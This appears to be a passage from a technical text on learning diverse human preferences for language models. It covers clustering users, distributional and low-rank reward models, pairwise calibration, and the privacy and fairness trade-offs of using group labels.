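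Before looking for hidden groups, a developer should check that people have lasting differences. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe three populations that would each split 50–50 on a question. In the first, everybody wavers. In the second, two equal camps hold firm opposite views. In the third, nobody has a preference but the form requires a choice. A developer cannot distinguish these populations from anonymous forced choices.

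If people are split into camps, as in the earlier example with a 36% minority, asking each person the same question twice reveals the split, because people disagree with one another more often than with their own earlier answers. A "no preference" option identifies the people who do not want to choose.

If the differences last, an algorithm can sort users by their choices. Chakraborty and colleagues use a form of expectation–maximisation, which alternates between guessing each user's group and fitting the groups' rewards:

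1. Choose the number of clusters and start with a reward model for each.
2. Put each user in the cluster whose reward model makes their recorded choices most probable.
3. Refit each cluster's reward model to its members' choices.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the clusters settle.

In a test on 60 simulated users, 30 from each of two groups, the method placed all of them correctly after four rounds. GPT-4 again played the users, with opposed tastes, and they were probably much easier to separate than real people.

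The method requires several answers from each person and a record of who gave each answer. Suppose each user in the running example compares A with C only once, at β = 4. About 92% of the minority picks C, but so does 23% of the majority, and the majority group is four times as large. Even with perfect reward models, about half of the people in the "minority" cluster would belong to the majority.

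Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, instead give each user a probability of belonging to each cluster, based on the user's choices and the cluster's size. A user who picked C once would have a 50% chance of being in the minority, and one who picked it three times out of three would have a 94% chance. The method trains one policy per cluster with DPO, weighting users by these probabilities. It can then combine the policies into one, limiting how much worse off any cluster is than under its own policy.

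The researchers tested this on simulated users whose answers followed survey results from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, with 32 questions per user. The combined policy's largest shortfall was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO. Before the researchers combined the policies, the best cluster policy for each country predicted choices correctly 73.5% of the time on average, compared with 73.0% for a single DPO model. Britain, the smallest group, gained the most, rising from 68.1% to 71.0%.

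### Why three options reveal more than two

If each user makes only one comparison, even unlimited data may not reveal the hidden groups. Chidambaram and colleagues prove this with two equally sized groups whose tastes are opposite. Suppose responses have a religious content of −1, 0 or 1, and a user's reward is that number multiplied by their taste for religious answers. Half of the users have a taste of 2 and the other half −2. In any comparison, one group's preference cancels the other's, so each response wins half the time. A population that did not care about religious content would produce the same data.

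If users instead choose from all three responses, the populations make different choices. People who do not care pick each response a third of the time. In the divided population, the neutral response gets 12% of the choices and each of the others gets 44%.

A theorem from economics generalises this. With unlimited users, one choice per user from three or more responses is enough to determine the whole distribution of tastes. The theorem assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features, that the responses vary enough in those features, and that the responses a user sees do not depend on their tastes. It also assumes a technical condition on how common extreme tastes are.

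Comparisons between two responses can work too, if each user makes many varied ones. The number needed grows with the number of features, which can be in the thousands for a language model. Asking users to choose among three responses takes much less data, but it shows only how common each taste is. A developer might learn that 20% of users want religious answers without being able to tell which users they are.

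In a simulation with one choice per user, two of the three groups had opposite personalities. Predictions for these two groups were 52% and 55% accurate when users chose between two options, and 58% accurate for both groups when users chose among three. Training with the true group labels raised accuracy to 76% and 77%, so adding a third option achieved only a small part of the improvement possible with labels.

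### Sharing what users have in common

Low-rank reward modelling also reduces the number of answers needed from each person, by assuming that everyone's preferences depend on a few shared traits. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave an early theoretical account in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. With 4,096 features, ten traits and 1,000 users, a linear version of their method has about 51,000 numbers to learn, compared with 4.1 million if each user has a separate model.

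The theory assumes that users differ substantially along every trait, which rules out the earlier case where too few people care whether an answer is religious. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) examines whether this diversity is necessary and sufficient.

Park and colleagues also analyse clusters of users. Using more clusters matches people's tastes more closely but leaves less data for each cluster. A later paper, *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025), does not assume that the developer knows the number of clusters. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) learns clusters and rewards together, instead of first fitting a model to each user's scarce data. With 30 users and 50 answers from each, this produced more accurate clusters.

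A developer can test whether personalisation captures real differences between users. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) predicts a user's new choices twice, once with that user's own reward direction and once with the direction of another user chosen at random. If both predictions are equally accurate, the personalised direction captures nothing useful about the individual.

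### Methods that need no groups

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced, gives each response a range of scores instead of one. In one version, response a has a mean score μ_a and a spread s_a, and

chance of choosing a over b = Φ((μ_a − μ_b)/√(s_a² + s_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread suggests that something unrecorded affects how people judge the response.

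The researchers tested the method on Anthropic data in which some labelers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When they trained on only one kind of judgment, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for one kind and 77% for the other. When they mixed the two without marking which was which, the figure fell to 53%, so the method detected the hidden disagreement.

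A developer can also rank responses by the low end of their score ranges. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. Ranking answers by the lowest 1% of their scores reduced this to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. In the running example, if the scores matched the true utilities, this rule would choose C, because A and B each have zero utility for someone. It would also choose E over D, as maximin does. It would ignore any group with a share below 1%.

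The method does not identify who dislikes a response. It also treats the scores of different responses as independent, so it can't show that the people who like B are the ones who dislike A.

Halpern and colleagues keep more of this structure by learning several complete reward functions, each with a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that score the first higher equals the share of people who prefer it. In the running example, one function with a weight of 80% could rank A, C, B, and another with a weight of 20% could rank B, C, A. They prove that a number of functions proportional to 1/ε is enough to achieve an average squared error of ε, however many people there are. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard, so they add one function at a time to correct the remaining errors.

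On four datasets, sets of two to four functions matched the vote shares better than could any single function that always selects one option in each pair. This standard is fairly easy to beat, because such a function predicts a unanimous vote on every pair.

Pairwise calibration does not identify the real groups, since different populations can produce the same vote shares, and it guarantees nothing about choices among three or more responses. It can also count noise as disagreement. At β = 4, users in the running example choose C over A 37% of the time, so a calibrated set would give a weight of 37% to functions that score C above A, though only 20% of users prefer C.

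Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove extreme functions while staying approximately calibrated, and this could remove a minority's function. The developer chooses a multiple, and a function counts as an outlier if its rate of disagreement with people is more than that multiple of the best single function's rate. In the running example, the majority's ranking disagrees with 20% of users on every pair and the minority's with 80%, so any multiple below 4 would remove the minority's function.

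The developer must still decide how to use the functions. Picking one at random according to its weight gives the minority only 0.20, as random dictatorship does. Letting users pick the kind of answer they want would give both groups 1, and no one would have to state their religion.

### Objections to using membership

GLHF requires data on each user's groups, both during training and afterwards. In the running example, that could mean keeping a record of people's religion, which could leak or be used for other purposes. One option is to let users decline to answer and to treat "did not say" as a group with its own benchmark. This protects privacy, but if the majority and the minority decline at equal rates, A is the best single response for the new group, and its minority members get nothing.

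Another reply is to use group labels only for testing. Wu and Bodhwani consider demographic labels easiest to defend when they are used to define and audit a population, and warn against assuming that a group has one standard viewpoint. But if the model can't use any information about the user, everyone gets the same lottery, and the most that lottery can guarantee each group in the running example is 0.636.

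Labels can also lead to stereotyping. Suppose 10% of the people in a religious group want secular answers. Always serving B gives the group an average of 0.90, and always serving C gives it 0.61, so B sets the benchmark. The 10% then get 0, although C would have given them 0.70. Halpern and colleagues cite evidence that models instructed to imitate a group often produce stereotyped answers. GLHF avoids that problem by learning from members' own choices, but it still treats people with the same memberships alike. A developer can reduce the harm by letting a user's explicit request override the label.

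People might also misstate which group they belong to. Once training is over, this usually harms nobody else, because one user's lottery doesn't affect another's. Someone with unusual tastes might even get better answers by naming a different group. False claims during training are more serious, especially for small groups. If 5% of everyone else claimed to belong to a group with a 1% share, they would outnumber its real members five to one.

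Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under ordinary training, labelers can benefit from lying about their preferences. Park and colleagues design charges that make honest answers the best strategy for labelers, but these charges would not verify who belongs to a group, which is a different problem.

### Who should draw up the list

The simplest approach is to have a developer or regulator name a few protected groups, such as racial and gender groups. Anyone can then check the results, but groups defined by a combination of traits can be missed. Kearns and colleagues would instead choose a set of attributes and let an auditor search their combinations. This finds groups that nobody thought to name, but only if someone recorded the relevant attributes.

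Halpern and colleagues prefer not to define groups in advance. They argue that preferences change with context, while using fixed groups assumes that members' preferences stay stable. Their approach avoids arbitrary categories, but a reward function learned from votes has no identifiable members who could object to how the developer represents them.

Social choice theory usually starts from individual voters, so a developer who uses it does not have to list groups but still has to decide who votes. In the college example, counting every customer equally would not help low-income students, because most of the customers are well off.

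Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to state whose preferences define success and what the model should do when people disagree. The model could present the range of views, follow a particular view on request, or express each view in proportion to how common it is. Of the 70 works they reviewed, 29 specified both an aim and an observed population clearly enough to classify. None of the 29 tested whether a model covered the range of views within a country or a demographic group.

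The people affected are often best placed to notice a missing group, particularly when the data doesn't record the relevant trait. With GLHF, a developer has little statistical reason to refuse their requests to add a group, because a longer list only slightly increases the number of comparisons each group needs.
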